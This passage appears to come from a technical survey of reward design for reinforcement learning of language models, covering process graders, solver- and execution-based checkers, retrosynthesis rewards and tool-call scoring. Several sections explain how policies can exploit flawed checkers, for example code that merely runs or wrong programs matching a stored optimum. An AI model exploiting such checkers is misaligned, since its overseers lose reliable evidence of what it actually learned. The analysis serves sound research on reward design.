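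Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with PRIME and, for comparison, with outcome rewards alone. After 240 steps, the PRIME version averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, and the outcome-only version averaged 36.9%. The two tied at 20.0% on AIME 2024. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. Its benchmark average rose to 43.9% after 592 steps, but the outcome-only run stopped at 240, so only the 240-step results are comparable. Even at equal steps, PRIME uses more computation because it has to run and update a second model.

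The updates to the grader were essential. When Cui and colleagues kept a pretrained grader fixed, it became worse at distinguishing correct rollouts from wrong ones as the policy changed. Graders they kept updating on the policy's latest rollouts became more accurate. Pretraining the grader on 500,000 additional examples led to worse results than starting it as a copy of the initial policy. Cui and colleagues suspect that the copy did better because it learned only from rollouts like the ones it had to grade.

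PRIME addresses DeepSeek's complaint about the burden of retraining better than the worry about faulty grades. Fan and colleagues report that a pretrained grader from the PRIME project, which learned from outcomes alone, scored only 34.5 on ProcessBench. Their implicit-reward grader reached 41.5 after training on 197,000 labeled solutions. So an implicit reward can apparently help a policy learn without being good at locating mistakes. It may do so by making rough distinctions among tokens that average out over many rollouts, although the PRIME experiments don't establish this.

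### Written critiques

The graders described so far score a step directly, whereas a generative grader first writes an explanation. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes an influential example, GenPRM, which writes out its reasoning before deciding whether a step is correct. Writing an explanation lets the grader redo a calculation and, at least in principle, check an unfamiliar method on its merits.

According to Fan and colleagues, GenPRM and a similar grader called ThinkPRM were trained on critiques from larger reasoning models, filtered against continuation results or human labels. A grader trained this way can miss the same kinds of errors as the larger model, but the results are much better than those of the earlier graders. The 32-billion-parameter GenPRM scores 77.6 on ProcessBench.

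Most of this work concerns mathematics, where logic determines whether a step is valid. *PRO-Step* trains a generative grader for systems that search documents while they reason. In these systems, a step can be logically sound but rest on a claim that the retrieved passages don't support, so the grader checks both the logic and the support for the claim.

Training that makes a grader better at judging one kind of solution doesn't always make it better at judging others. *LeanPRM* (2026) trained graders of written proofs with supervision grounded in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 45.7% to 75.0% on the project's own benchmark. Its scores on ProcessBench and another public benchmark, PRMBench, changed by no more than 0.4 points.

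### Valid steps on unfamiliar routes

Graders both accept incorrect steps and reject correct ones, and an overall score can hide which error is more common. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists the two rates on PRMBench. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 31% of incorrect ones. The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM caught 74% of incorrect steps but accepted only 52% of correct ones. Youden's index J, the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect steps, is 0.26 for both, so they are about equally informative even though the Qwen grader is more prone to false acceptances and GenPRM to false rejections.

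Agrawal and colleagues consider leniency the more dangerous fault. They attribute it partly to the training data, because 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct but only 14% of the solutions are. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are correct, and a grader accepts all of those and 30% of the wrong ones. The probability that an accepted solution is correct is then 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 45%, and drawing more samples doesn't raise it. If the grader never accepts a wrong solution but rejects some correct ones, drawing enough samples will produce a correct solution that it accepts.

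That argument holds for selection, where any correct solution is enough. False rejections do more harm in training when they fall on one route. As with final-answer matching, the policy then learns to avoid that route, and later samples may not contain it at all. We can't tell from an average like GenPRM's 48% false-rejection rate whether the rejected steps come mostly from unusual solutions.

Learned graders may sometimes give low scores to valid but unusual steps. A grader trained on examples learns which features usually accompany a good label. If most solutions to Game of 24 puzzles in its training set stay in whole numbers, and most attempts that use fractions fail, 8÷3 will get a low score even when it starts the only solution the policy has found. A reward based on that score then discourages the step, so the grader gets fewer examples that could correct its scoring.

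Agrawal and colleagues' method may add to the problem. It trains a grader to score a correct next step above a wrong one, and it creates more wrong examples by presenting a later step from the same solution as the next one. With a quadratic equation, for instance, the grader learns to mark down the final root if it appears before the simplifications. This reduced false acceptances on PRMBench from 69% to 47%, and it might also discourage miracle steps. But some solvers can factor a simple quadratic by inspection and write the root at once, which the training examples treat as an error. Agrawal and colleagues did not test separately for such shortcuts.

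Labels based on a model's confidence could also penalize valid but unusual routes, because the model could easily be less confident on them. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, use a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks. They label a step as good if the router's scores strongly favor the subnetworks it selects and stay steady during the step. The labels need no extra sampling or known answers. A grader trained on them helped choose where five models restarted a solution, and it matched or beat graders trained on continuation labels in all 30 comparisons. However, the labels rank each step against the others in the same solution, so even a flawless solution has low-rated steps.

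### Learning to grade steps from verdicts alone

Fan and colleagues developed TIPS, a method that uses few resources to train a grader that writes critiques. The grader receives a problem and a finished solution, reasons about them, labels each step as valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the step labels.

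GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces the step labels along with the verdict. This is usually a weakness, but it helps here because a response that finds the real mistake is more likely to end in the right verdict. Training therefore favors careful checking, even though nobody has told the model which steps are wrong.

The grader learned from only 3,200 solutions, each labeled right or wrong as a whole. It now has one of the best published scores on ProcessBench:

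| Grader | Source of labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with *Math-Shepherd* data | continuations | 28.9 |
| EurusPRM, first stage (implicit reward) | outcomes | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K | people | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, no grader training | none | 60.3 |
| GenPRM-32B | continuations and a stronger model | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
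| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | outcomes | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, no grader training | none | 87.9 |

The graders differ in size and in the models they started from, so the table doesn't rank the label sources. But a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model that wasn't trained for grading beats an older, larger model trained on human labels, which shows how much general reasoning ability helps. TIPS also depends on written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had a similar model output its labels without reasoning first, training improved its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

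To improve a model's grading, the reward has to be for judging solutions. *LeanPRM* reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model to solve problems raised its accuracy on them from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its score for grading proofs stayed within a point of the untrained model's.

Fan and colleagues also work out when verdicts should teach a model about steps. Measured in bits, the information that its written reasoning contains about the steps is at least

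H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R)

D is the true outcome, Y is the set of true step labels, and R is what the model has computed before it starts writing. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome at that point. The second grows with the error rate of the verdicts, as long as that rate is below one half. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even given the true step labels.

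Suppose the first term is 0.9 bits and the verdicts are wrong 5% of the time, which makes the second term 0.29 bits. In mathematics, the outcome nearly always follows from the steps, so the third term might be 0.1 bits, and the reasoning must then contain at least 0.51 bits about the steps. If steps and outcomes are only loosely related, the third term might be 0.6 bits, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.01 bits.

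This matches results on tasks where a model searches for information or uses software tools. TIPS raised accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, and one model's accuracy fell on one of the four benchmarks. Fan and colleagues explain that attempts at these tasks often fail because of a missing action, too little evidence or unproductive exploration, with no single step that is clearly wrong. When a task has many valid paths, a step's correctness can be an even weaker guide to the outcome, since an attempt may recover from a bad step by another route and still succeed.

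A model can also learn to give better verdicts without checking the steps properly. One older Qwen model kept improving at verdicts while its step labels peaked early and then got worse. A version of the same model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the responses start getting shorter.

Finding errors and choosing solutions are different skills. TIPS raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score, which measures error-finding, by about 25 points. When the same model chose among eight solutions to each problem, its accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%, although picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 78.1%. Fan and colleagues tested the grader in these two roles, but not as a reward for training a policy.

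## Checking a solution by running it

A learned grader reads a solution and estimates how good it is. If the solution is a program, a formula or a plan, a reward function can run it instead and score what happens. How much that reveals depends on what the check looks for. From weakest to strongest, a check can establish that a solution

1. parses, meaning that it follows the rules of its notation;
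2. runs without an error;
3. satisfies the constraints stated in the task;
4. reaches the goal.

In the puzzle of making 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6, the candidates look like this:

| Expression | Parses | Runs | Uses each number once | Equals 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×4×(3− | no | – | – | – |
| 3÷(6−4−2) | yes | no | yes | – |
| 12+12 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 6+4+3+2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6×3+4+2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

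Since 12+12 equals 24 but breaks the rules, a sound reward has to require the constraints and the goal together.

Rewarding code for parsing and running works much like a process reward, because code that runs is a step toward a solution. This reward can give different scores to rollouts that all fail, but a policy can also collect it without solving anything. Rewarding a solution for meeting the goal and constraints is an outcome reward, and in the puzzle this check needs no reference solution.

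### Solvers as checkers

In optimization modeling, a language model turns a description of a decision problem into a mathematical program, which consists of variables, constraints and a quantity to minimize or maximize. Specialized software called a solver then finds the best values. Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, give an example about a golf course. A golf cart carries four guests and a pull cart carries one. At most 60% of the carts may be golf carts, and the course must transport at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. With x golf carts and y pull carts, the program is

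minimize x + y, where 4x + y ≥ 80, x ≤ 0.6(x + y), and x and y are whole numbers

The best plan uses 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts, 29 in all. Many different programs produce this result. One might write the second constraint as y ≥ ⅔x, and another might use a different solver, so comparing code with a stored program would reject many correct programs.

Running the program avoids that problem, but the solver has only the constraints the policy wrote. If the policy leaves one out, the solver will return a correct solution to the wrong problem. Researchers therefore store the correct optimal value, here 29, and compare the solver's result with it. The reward needs no reference program, but its last step is still to match the final answer.

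Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a reward that depends on running the model's code in *Solver-Informed RL*. A response earns 0.5 for the required format, 1 more if its code runs, and 2 more if the optimal value the code finds is within 0.01 of the stored one. A correctly formatted response whose code runs but gives the wrong value therefore earns 1.5 out of 3.5.

With GRPO, partial credit can let the policy learn from a group of programs that are all wrong. (Chen and colleagues used a related algorithm that compares rewards across a whole batch of problems.) Suppose all four programs in a group give wrong values, but two of them run. The rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the programs that run get advantages of +1 and the others get −1. A right-or-wrong reward would be the same for all four, and the policy would learn nothing from them. If one of the four is correct, the rewards might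 be 3.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the advantage of the programs that run but give wrong values drops to −0.23. On problems that the policy never solves, however, training keeps rewarding code that merely runs.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 problems. It averaged 62.1% on five benchmarks. The best earlier model trained on worked examples averaged 55.4%, and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, averaged 61.0%. Some of the comparison scores come from other papers, and Chen and colleagues corrected errors in some test problems, so the one-point lead over DeepSeek-V3 means little.

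Chen and colleagues found that many programs ran but gave the wrong answer. On a benchmark of industrial problems, 96% of their trained model's programs ran but only 33% gave the right value. On OptMATH, a harder set, 88.1% ran and 29.0% were right. When the team removed the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, the share of OptMATH programs that ran fell to 72.5%, but accuracy fell only to 27.5%.

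In a second stage of training, a correct program earns an extra point if it uses advanced techniques, such as yes-or-no variables or nonlinear formulas, so two correct programs for the same problem can earn 3.5 and 4.5 points. The bonus makes sense if hard problems need those techniques, but a program earns it even when its problem doesn't. Training with the bonus from the start gave the best score on OptMATH, 31.1%, but lowered the score on an easy benchmark from 96.3% to 92.2%.

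The stored values can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues generated most of their problems by machine and had a language model attempt each one in ten roles. They chose the answer with the most agreement on both the structure of the program and its optimal value. They discarded problems that a 32-billion-parameter model got right in at least eight of ten attempts. This removes problems that offer little to learn from, but it probably also raises the share of wrong stored values among the rest.

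### The right value from the wrong program

In *PEARL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) let the policy run code, read the error messages and revise its program before answering. Their reward gives 0.1 for including a tool call, 0.2 for a final program that the scorer can extract, and 1 for an optimal value within 0.001 of the stored one. Code that runs without errors earns no direct reward, but the policy can use the execution feedback to fix its program.

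Lu and colleagues call agreement on the optimal value "a practical proxy, not a certificate" of correctness. A program with too few or too many constraints can still reach the stored value and earn full reward, and they did not measure how often this happens. Their scorer also doesn't check that the solver proved the value optimal, so a run that stopped early at the right value would pass.

The golf course problem shows how a faulty program can pass. Suppose the policy writes the 60% rule as y ≥ 0.6x, or at least 0.6 pull carts for every golf cart, when the correct constraint is y ≥ ⅔x. The program's minimum is still 29 carts, so it gets full reward. But the solver may return 18 golf carts and 11 pull carts, which breaks the rule because 62% of the carts are golf carts.

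One remedy is to check the plan as well as its value, by testing the returned numbers against constraints written independently of the policy. This would catch the plan with 18 golf carts. However, 17 and 12 is also an optimal plan for the faulty program, and if the solver returns that one, the error goes unnoticed. Changing the numbers in the problem is more reliable. With 81 guests, the correct minimum is 30 carts, but the faulty program still gives 29. The designer then needs correct values for several versions of each problem, which makes the training data more expensive.

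An optimal value is not enough if the task asks for the decisions themselves, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right Answers, Costly Models*. For example, a manager who has to order the carts needs a plan that obeys the rules.

Li and colleagues also found that correct programs for the same problem can take very different amounts of time to run. In one case, a program written by GPT-5.5 reached the same optimal value as an expert's program but needed about 236 times as much solver time. A reward based only on the value is the same for both, unless a time limit stops the slower one. Guan and colleagues stopped each program after ten seconds. Under that limit, if an efficient program takes a tenth of a second, a correct program that takes 236 times as long, about 24 seconds, would be rejected.

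### Solver outcomes compared with worked solutions

Guan and colleagues tested whether solver outcomes can replace worked solutions in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 3,000 problems, using only the descriptions and the optimal values. For comparison, they trained the same model to imitate worked solutions, including the mathematical reasoning and the code, following an earlier method called ORLM.

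Averaged over five benchmarks, the outcome-trained model scored 60.5%, the imitation-trained model 59.4% and the untrained model 42.3%. Most of the 1.1-point lead comes from a four-point difference on one small benchmark, so it is safer to say that training on solver outcomes matched training on worked solutions than that it did better. The scoring was also lenient, accepting any value within 5% of the correct one. A program that didn't require a whole number of carts would give 28.57 for the golf course and count as correct. The training reward was much stricter and would have rejected that answer.

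The difference was far larger when Guan and colleagues switched to a solver that neither model had trained on. The outcome-trained model averaged about 53% and the untrained model 38%, but the imitation-trained model fell to 3%, apparently because it had learned to write code for one solver. This suggests that rewarding results leaves a model freer to write programs in other valid ways, even though the outcome-trained model had also trained with only one solver.

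Outcome rewards still need some initial successes. With COPT, a solver the model had rarely encountered, it scored zero on every benchmark before training. Guan and colleagues first trained it to imitate 100 translated programs, which raised its average score to about 57%. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 61%.

Two mathematics graduate students also checked solutions to 516 problems by hand. They judged the constraint code correct in 59.7% of cases for the outcome-trained model, 58.3% for the untrained model and 78.7% for the imitation-trained model. Guan and colleagues attribute the imitation-trained model's higher score to practice with reference programs, and note that the outcome-trained model did slightly better on the reasoning behind the constraints. But the pattern could also arise because the reward misses constraint errors that leave the optimal value unchanged.

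A breakdown of errors also supports this. Reinforcement learning cut mistakes in the variables, such as allowing fractions of a cart, from 6.6% to 0.8% of solutions, while constraint errors fell only from 18.0% to 16.1%. Guan and colleagues observe that mistakes in the variables directly affect the optimal value.

### Many routes to one molecule

Retrosynthesis works backwards from a target molecule to reactants that could make it and, over several steps, to materials a chemist can buy. One target often has many valid routes. Running a proposed route means carrying out the reactions in a laboratory, which is too slow for a training loop, so rewards rely on records of past reactions or on simulation.

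The usual test is an exact match with one recorded set of reactants. In an example from *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the patent record for one target uses a compound containing tin, but the model proposed a different, well-known type of reaction that would avoid tin waste. Exact match marks this proposal wrong, as it would a mixture that could never react.

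Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning*, compare a proposed route with every known route to the target. They look at the starting materials and measure the overlap as

overlap = number of materials in both sets ÷ number of different materials in the two sets together

A route earns 1.5 points if its starting materials match any known set, and otherwise earns 0.5 times its best overlap with a known set. Any route in a readable format earns another 0.5 points. A full match loses up to 1 point for invalid notation and unnecessary steps.

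Suppose the known sets for a target are {A, B, C} and {D, E}. A route from D and E earns 1.5, although it has nothing in common with the first set. A route from A, B and F has two materials in common with the first set, out of four between them, so it earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This route may be impossible, yet it scores higher than a route from G and H that would work perfectly, which earns zero for its materials. The reward also checks only the notation of the intermediate reactions, so a route with the right materials and impossible chemistry can earn nearly the full reward.

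Reinforcement learning with this reward raised accuracy from 33.9% to 36.6% when the model made one attempt per target. The complete system, which combines 16 attempts and chooses how to write down the target molecule, reached 45.5%, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier system. Like the reward, the test counts matches with known sets, so these figures can't show whether the model also got better at finding valid routes that nobody had recorded.

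### A model that predicts the product

Lan and colleagues add a check that can accept unrecorded reactants. They give the proposed reactants to a forward model, which is trained to predict the product of a reaction. If the model predicts the target molecule, the proposal passes. This "round trip" is used instead of running the reaction.

Their reward combines the forward check with exact match. In the main version, a proposal earns 1 if it passes both, 0.8 if it only matches the record, 0.2 if it only passes the forward check, and −1 if it fails both. They tried two other sets of values as well:

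| Reward for both / record only / forward only / neither | Exact match | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 83.1% |
| 1 / 0.8 / 0.2 / −1 | 57.9% | 90.1% |
| 1 / 1 / 0 / −1 | 48.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 / 1 / 1 / −1 | 52.4% | 88.3% |

Surprisingly, the version that gives no reward for passing only the forward check had the highest round-trip accuracy. Lan and colleagues do not establish why, so drawing conclusions from the exact values would be unwise.

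Even the main version can discourage a valid unrecorded proposal. Suppose half of the policy's attempts pass both checks, 30% pass only the forward check and 20% fail both. The mean reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. A proposal that passes only the forward check earns 0.2, which is below the mean, so training with a group baseline would make it less likely. Lan and colleagues use a different algorithm, but it also compares each choice with the alternatives.

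The forward model makes mistakes, and training can reward proposals that pass only because of them. The model predicts a single product for any reactants, so it may predict the target from a mixture that would not react or would mostly form something else. Its prediction for a given mixture is also always the same, so if it wrongly accepts a proposal once, it will accept that proposal every time.

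A flawed pattern that always passes can therefore spread faster than sound chemistry, just as remembered answers can spread faster than derivations. Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes the forward check and 0 otherwise. Sound reactants make up 60% of attempts and pass 80% of the time, the flawed pattern makes up 5% and always passes, and everything else fails. The mean reward is 0.53, so sound reactants average 0.27 above the mean and the flawed pattern 0.47 above it. Round-trip accuracy rises as both become more common.

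Lan and colleagues used one frozen forward model for both the training reward and the round-trip scores. The rise from 83.1% to 90.1% could therefore reflect better chemistry, better exploitation of the model's errors, or both. A second forward model, trained separately and used only for evaluation, would help distinguish these, though two models trained on similar data may share some errors.

Lan and colleagues asked chemists to rank anonymized proposals for 131 targets. The chemists preferred the new model's reactants to those of a rival model, EditRetro, in 67.9% of cases, although EditRetro has the higher exact-match score. This is good evidence that exact match undervalues some sensible proposals. But the chemists did not see proposals from the same model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their rankings whether the forward check caused the improvement. They also preferred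 the new model's reactants to the recorded ones in 71.8% of cases. The recorded reactions come from patents and presumably worked, so the rankings measure how promising a reaction looks rather than whether it succeeds.

### Testing the checker

Before training begins, a designer can look for faults in a checker by running it on solutions already known to be correct or wrong, to see whether it accepts the correct ones and rejects the rest. The most informative wrong solutions are near misses, since almost any checker rejects nonsense.

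For a 24 puzzle with the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, a checker that only computes an expression's value accepts every correct answer. Testing it on a near miss such as 6×4, which leaves out two of the numbers, shows that it also accepts wrong ones. Requiring the stored expression, 6×4×(3−2), would reject 6×4, but it would also reject 6×3+4+2, a correct answer that passed before. Testing the repaired checker on all the earlier cases reveals the new fault.

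The correct solutions used to test a checker need to cover different methods, because testing many variations of one method doesn't show whether the checker accepts another. For example, some tests in SWE-bench Verified require a function name that the task never mentions, and a second working fix that uses a different name is enough to expose such a test. The number of solutions also matters, since a checker that wrongly rejects 10% of correct solutions still has a 4% chance of accepting 30 in a row (0.9³⁰).

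Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, applied this kind of testing to 12,275 programming contest problems, which come with many human solutions already marked right or wrong. They first reran the human solutions on the original tests to confirm those marks. A language model then wrote ten input generators for each problem, and each generator produced 15 candidate tests. Chambon and colleagues kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on the output and the test didn't cause too many crashes or timeouts.

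When a solution marked as correct fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the mark may be wrong, or the problem may be unsuitable. Chambon and colleagues therefore removed doubtful tests, solutions and problems, which left 2,723 problems, or 22% of the original number. As in *X-Coder*, relying on agreement is biased against problems that accept several outputs. These problems need a checker that examines the output itself, and the designer can test the checker on the different outputs of the human solutions.

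Chambon and colleagues also wanted to reward fast programs, so they tested whether their timings were repeatable. Rerunning the same code on the machines used for training changed its rank among human solutions by 41 percentile points on average. A policy rewarded on those timings would have learned mostly from noise, so they timed programs on separate, isolated machines instead.

Office work, such as writing a report from a spreadsheet, rarely comes with a checker or a set of solutions marked right or wrong. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write the checks for each task and then try to break them. In one example, a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. The report would pass a test that the file exists, so the system writes a check that recomputes the rate.

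Before using the checks, the system tests them on cases that should pass, cases with a deliberate error, and near misses. Other language models label these cases without seeing the checks. The system accepts a repair to the checks only if it fixes at least one failure, breaks no case that the checks previously got right, and leaves no case undecided. It then freezes the checks while an agent revises its work, because a higher score might otherwise only mean that the checks had become easier to pass.

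Feng and colleagues compared the resulting scores with those of the official graders on two benchmarks. When the official grader scored one of two attempts at a task higher, the checks either scored the same attempt higher or tied the two in 82.3% of pairs on one benchmark and 80.5% on the other. The system may have seen some of the attempts while building the checks, so agreement on new work could be lower.

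The rule for repairs protects labels equally whether they are right or wrong, and Feng and colleagues did not measure how accurate the labels are. They also used the checks only to revise and select finished work. Training a policy with the checks would be a harder test.

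## Rewarding the choice and order of tool calls

A request like "find me a cheap flight and book it" has no stored answer to match, and writing a checker for every such request takes a lot of work. But a policy that uses software tools leaves a record of its calls that a program can read. Each call consists of a tool name, argument names and a value for each argument. In the 24 puzzle, for example, a policy with a calculator might write multiply(a=6, b=4). Designers can therefore score a rollout on its calls alone. Most do so by comparing the calls with a reference call chain, a stored sequence of calls that solves the task.

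### ToolRL's four scores

Several later methods build on the reward that Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ToolRL*. It adds up four scores:

- Format earns 1 if the response contains the required sections in the right order, and 0 otherwise.
- Tool names earn the number of names that appear in both the rollout and the reference, divided by the number of different names in the two together.
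- Argument names earn the same kind of overlap, worked out separately for each reference call and the policy's matching call.
- Argument values earn 1 for every value identical to the one in the reference.

The scoring program pairs the policy's calls with the reference calls in whatever way gives the highest total. It then puts the last three scores on a scale from −3 to 3:

correctness reward = 6 × (total ÷ highest possible total) − 3

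With the point for format, a rollout earns between −3 and 4.

Suppose the reference for the puzzle is 6×4×(3−2), which takes three calls: multiply(6, 4), subtract(3, 2) and multiply(24, 1). The route 6×3+4+2 is also correct, but it calls multiply, add and add. The expression (3×2)×(6−4) uses each number once but equals 12 instead of 24. It calls multiply, subtract and multiply, the same tools as the reference in the same order.

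A common way to compare two lists of names is the F1 score, which is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the lists. The correct route has one match, so its F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ 6, or 1/3. The wrong route has three and gets 2 × 3 ÷ 6 = 1. ToolRL's overlap formula ignores repeated names but gives the same two numbers here. With three calls and two arguments each, the highest possible total is 1 + 3 + 6 = 10, and the full scores are

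| Score | 6×4×(3−2) = 24, the reference | 6×3+4+2 = 24 | (3×2)×(6−4) = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Argument names | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Argument values | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 2.33 | 5 |
| Correctness reward | 3 | −1.6 | 0 |

(The table assumes that a call can match only a reference call to the same tool.) In a GRPO group with two rollouts of each non-reference kind, the wrong rollouts would get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones −1. Exact matching of values is also strict within a single route. Writing multiply(4, 6) instead of multiply(6, 4) gives the same result but lowers the score by two of the ten points.

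For training, Qian and colleagues split long tasks into single steps and put the earlier steps in the prompt. A policy that starts the puzzle with multiply(6, 3) gets partial credit for that call but cannot go on to add 4 and 2, because the next training example continues from the stored history.

### What detailed scores add

Despite this problem, the reward works fairly well. Qian and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,000 examples, and the model's score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use, rose from 42.0% to 58.4%. Training the model to imitate the same examples instead lowered its score to 36.5%.

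Benchmarks of correct tool use test nearly the same thing the reward measures, so a better test is whether the models also answer questions correctly. Qian and colleagues gave the models a web search tool and questions that take several steps to answer, and scored only the final answers. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 44.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 52.0% to 60.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 69.6% to 72.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Learning to match reference calls improved performance on a task without them, though the gains were smaller for the stronger models. They did not train a model on final answers for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of reward works better.

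The detailed reward gave the smallest Qwen model a BFCL score of 46.2%, against 36.7% for an all-or-nothing version that requires every call to match exactly. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less than two points from the detailed reward. Most of the smallest model's gain came from recognizing when none of the available tools is relevant (56.4% against 12.2%). On one basic category of calls, the two versions were nearly level, at 78.0% and 76.4%.

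Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *ToolSample* that policies usually learn the tool names and argument names in a call together, but that filling in the right values is much harder. They therefore shift the weight toward values as training proceeds.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *MATCH* that adding up separate scores can credit arguments attached to the wrong tool. ToolRL's published formula doesn't require tool names to match before comparing arguments, but Feng and colleagues describe the same reward as having that condition. In the puzzle, dropping the condition would raise the wrong route from 5 points to 8, because its subtract(6, 4) and multiply(3, 2) have the same arguments as the reference's multiply(6, 4) and subtract(3, 2). The correct route would also gain three points.

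Liu and colleagues make each level of the reward depend on the one before. A call earns 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if all the argument names match, and a final 0.3 if all the values match too. Training on all the data with this reward gave 66.7% on API-Bank, another tool-use benchmark, compared with 64.3% for ToolRL's reward and 60.5% for an all-or-nothing one. The 2.4-point gain over ToolRL's reward can't be attributed to this dependence alone, because the two rewards differ in other ways. For instance, Liu and colleagues give no credit for a partly correct set of argument names.

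The gates don't help with alternative routes, because the "right tool" is still the one in the reference. The correct route to 24 would earn an average of 0.23 per reference call, and the route to 12 would earn 0.7.

### Calls that run and calls that match

A program can check some features of a good call without a reference. It can detect whether the call names a tool that exists, includes every required argument and runs without failing.

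*Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of test. Half of the score for each call compares its tool, argument structure and values with the reference, and the other half depends on whether the call runs. A second reward covers the order of the calls, but only where one call needs the result of another. In the puzzle's reference, 6×4 and 3−2 can come in either order, but the last multiplication must follow both.

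Cheng and colleagues first trained and tested an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 100 travel tasks, to see how much it could learn from these rewards. The share of turns it completed before its first failure rose from 37.5% to 52.1%. Training with only the score for individual calls gave 32.2%, and training with only the score for order gave 37.5%, so neither score helped on its own. When they trained on separate, synthetic tasks and tested on 1,000 benchmark tasks, the best run improved this model only from 34.4% to 36.4%, and other settings made it worse. A weaker model's score doubled, from 13.4% to 27.1%.

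Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, took the reference out of the score for individual calls. They built 20 simulated services, such as a bank, an email account and a shop, with 343 tools that run live during training. Their reward has five parts:

| Part | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether each call names an available tool (0.33), also has the required arguments with the right types (0.66), and also runs (1) | 0.5 |
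| Coverage | Share of reference steps that the policy completes, each after the steps it depends on | 0.5 |
| Tool names | Share of the policy's calls that use a tool from the reference | 0.2 |
| Argument values | Share of values that agree with the reference in matched calls | 0.1 |
| Efficiency | A penalty for calls beyond a budget | 0.15 |

A call counts toward coverage if it uses the right tool and argument names, even if the values are wrong. A policy could raise its coverage by making extra calls until some match, so the reward penalizes calls beyond a budget. The budget is 1.5 times the number of reference calls, rounded up, so a task with four reference calls allows six without penalty.

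In the puzzle, every call on both routes is valid and runs, so both earn the full 0.5 for validity. The wrong route again scores higher on the other parts, with full marks for coverage and tool names. Its total is 1.2 out of a possible 1.3, while 6×3+4+2 covers one reference step in three and totals about 0.78.

Abdelaziz and colleagues trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the smallest model improved from 18.8% to 29.0%, but two of the others gained less than a point. All four improved by 3.5 to 6.8 points on τ²-bench, which measures how often an agent resolves a simulated customer's requests. Training them to imitate the reference conversations instead made three of the four worse on τ²-bench, with one falling from 25.8% to 11.5%.

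Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained the smallest model without each part of the reward in turn to find out which parts mattered. Removing the score for tool names lowered the model's BFCL score by 6.0 points, and removing validity lowered it by 5.2. On τ²-bench, however, the model did slightly better without validity or without coverage, the two parts with the most weight, and scored 4.2 points lower without the score for argument values.

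These differences are hard to interpret. In another test, Abdelaziz and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed only the language model that wrote the training conversations. The smallest model's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, yet they describe that test's results as within noise. By that standard, almost all of the differences between the reward's parts would also be within noise.

### Making room for other routes

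Designers who keep a reference can at least allow harmless variations from it. Order is the easiest requirement to relax. *ToolLIFT* (2026) compares only which functions a plan uses and how many times, so independent steps can come in any order. This comparison would accept 3−2 before 6×4, but would still give 6×3+4+2 a low score for using different operations.

*OrchDAG* (2025) instead represents the reference as a graph, with an arrow from each call to any call that uses its result. The reward depends on how many edits it takes to turn the policy's graph into the reference graph. Two calls match only if they have the same tool, argument names and values. In the puzzle, neither the correct route, 6×3+4+2, nor the route to 12 shares a call with the reference, so each needs three replacements. The route to 12 has the same shape as the reference, with two independent calculations that feed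 a third. The correct route is a chain in which each calculation feeds the next, so it also needs one arrow removed and one added. If all edits count equally, the correct route is five edits from the reference and the wrong one is only three.

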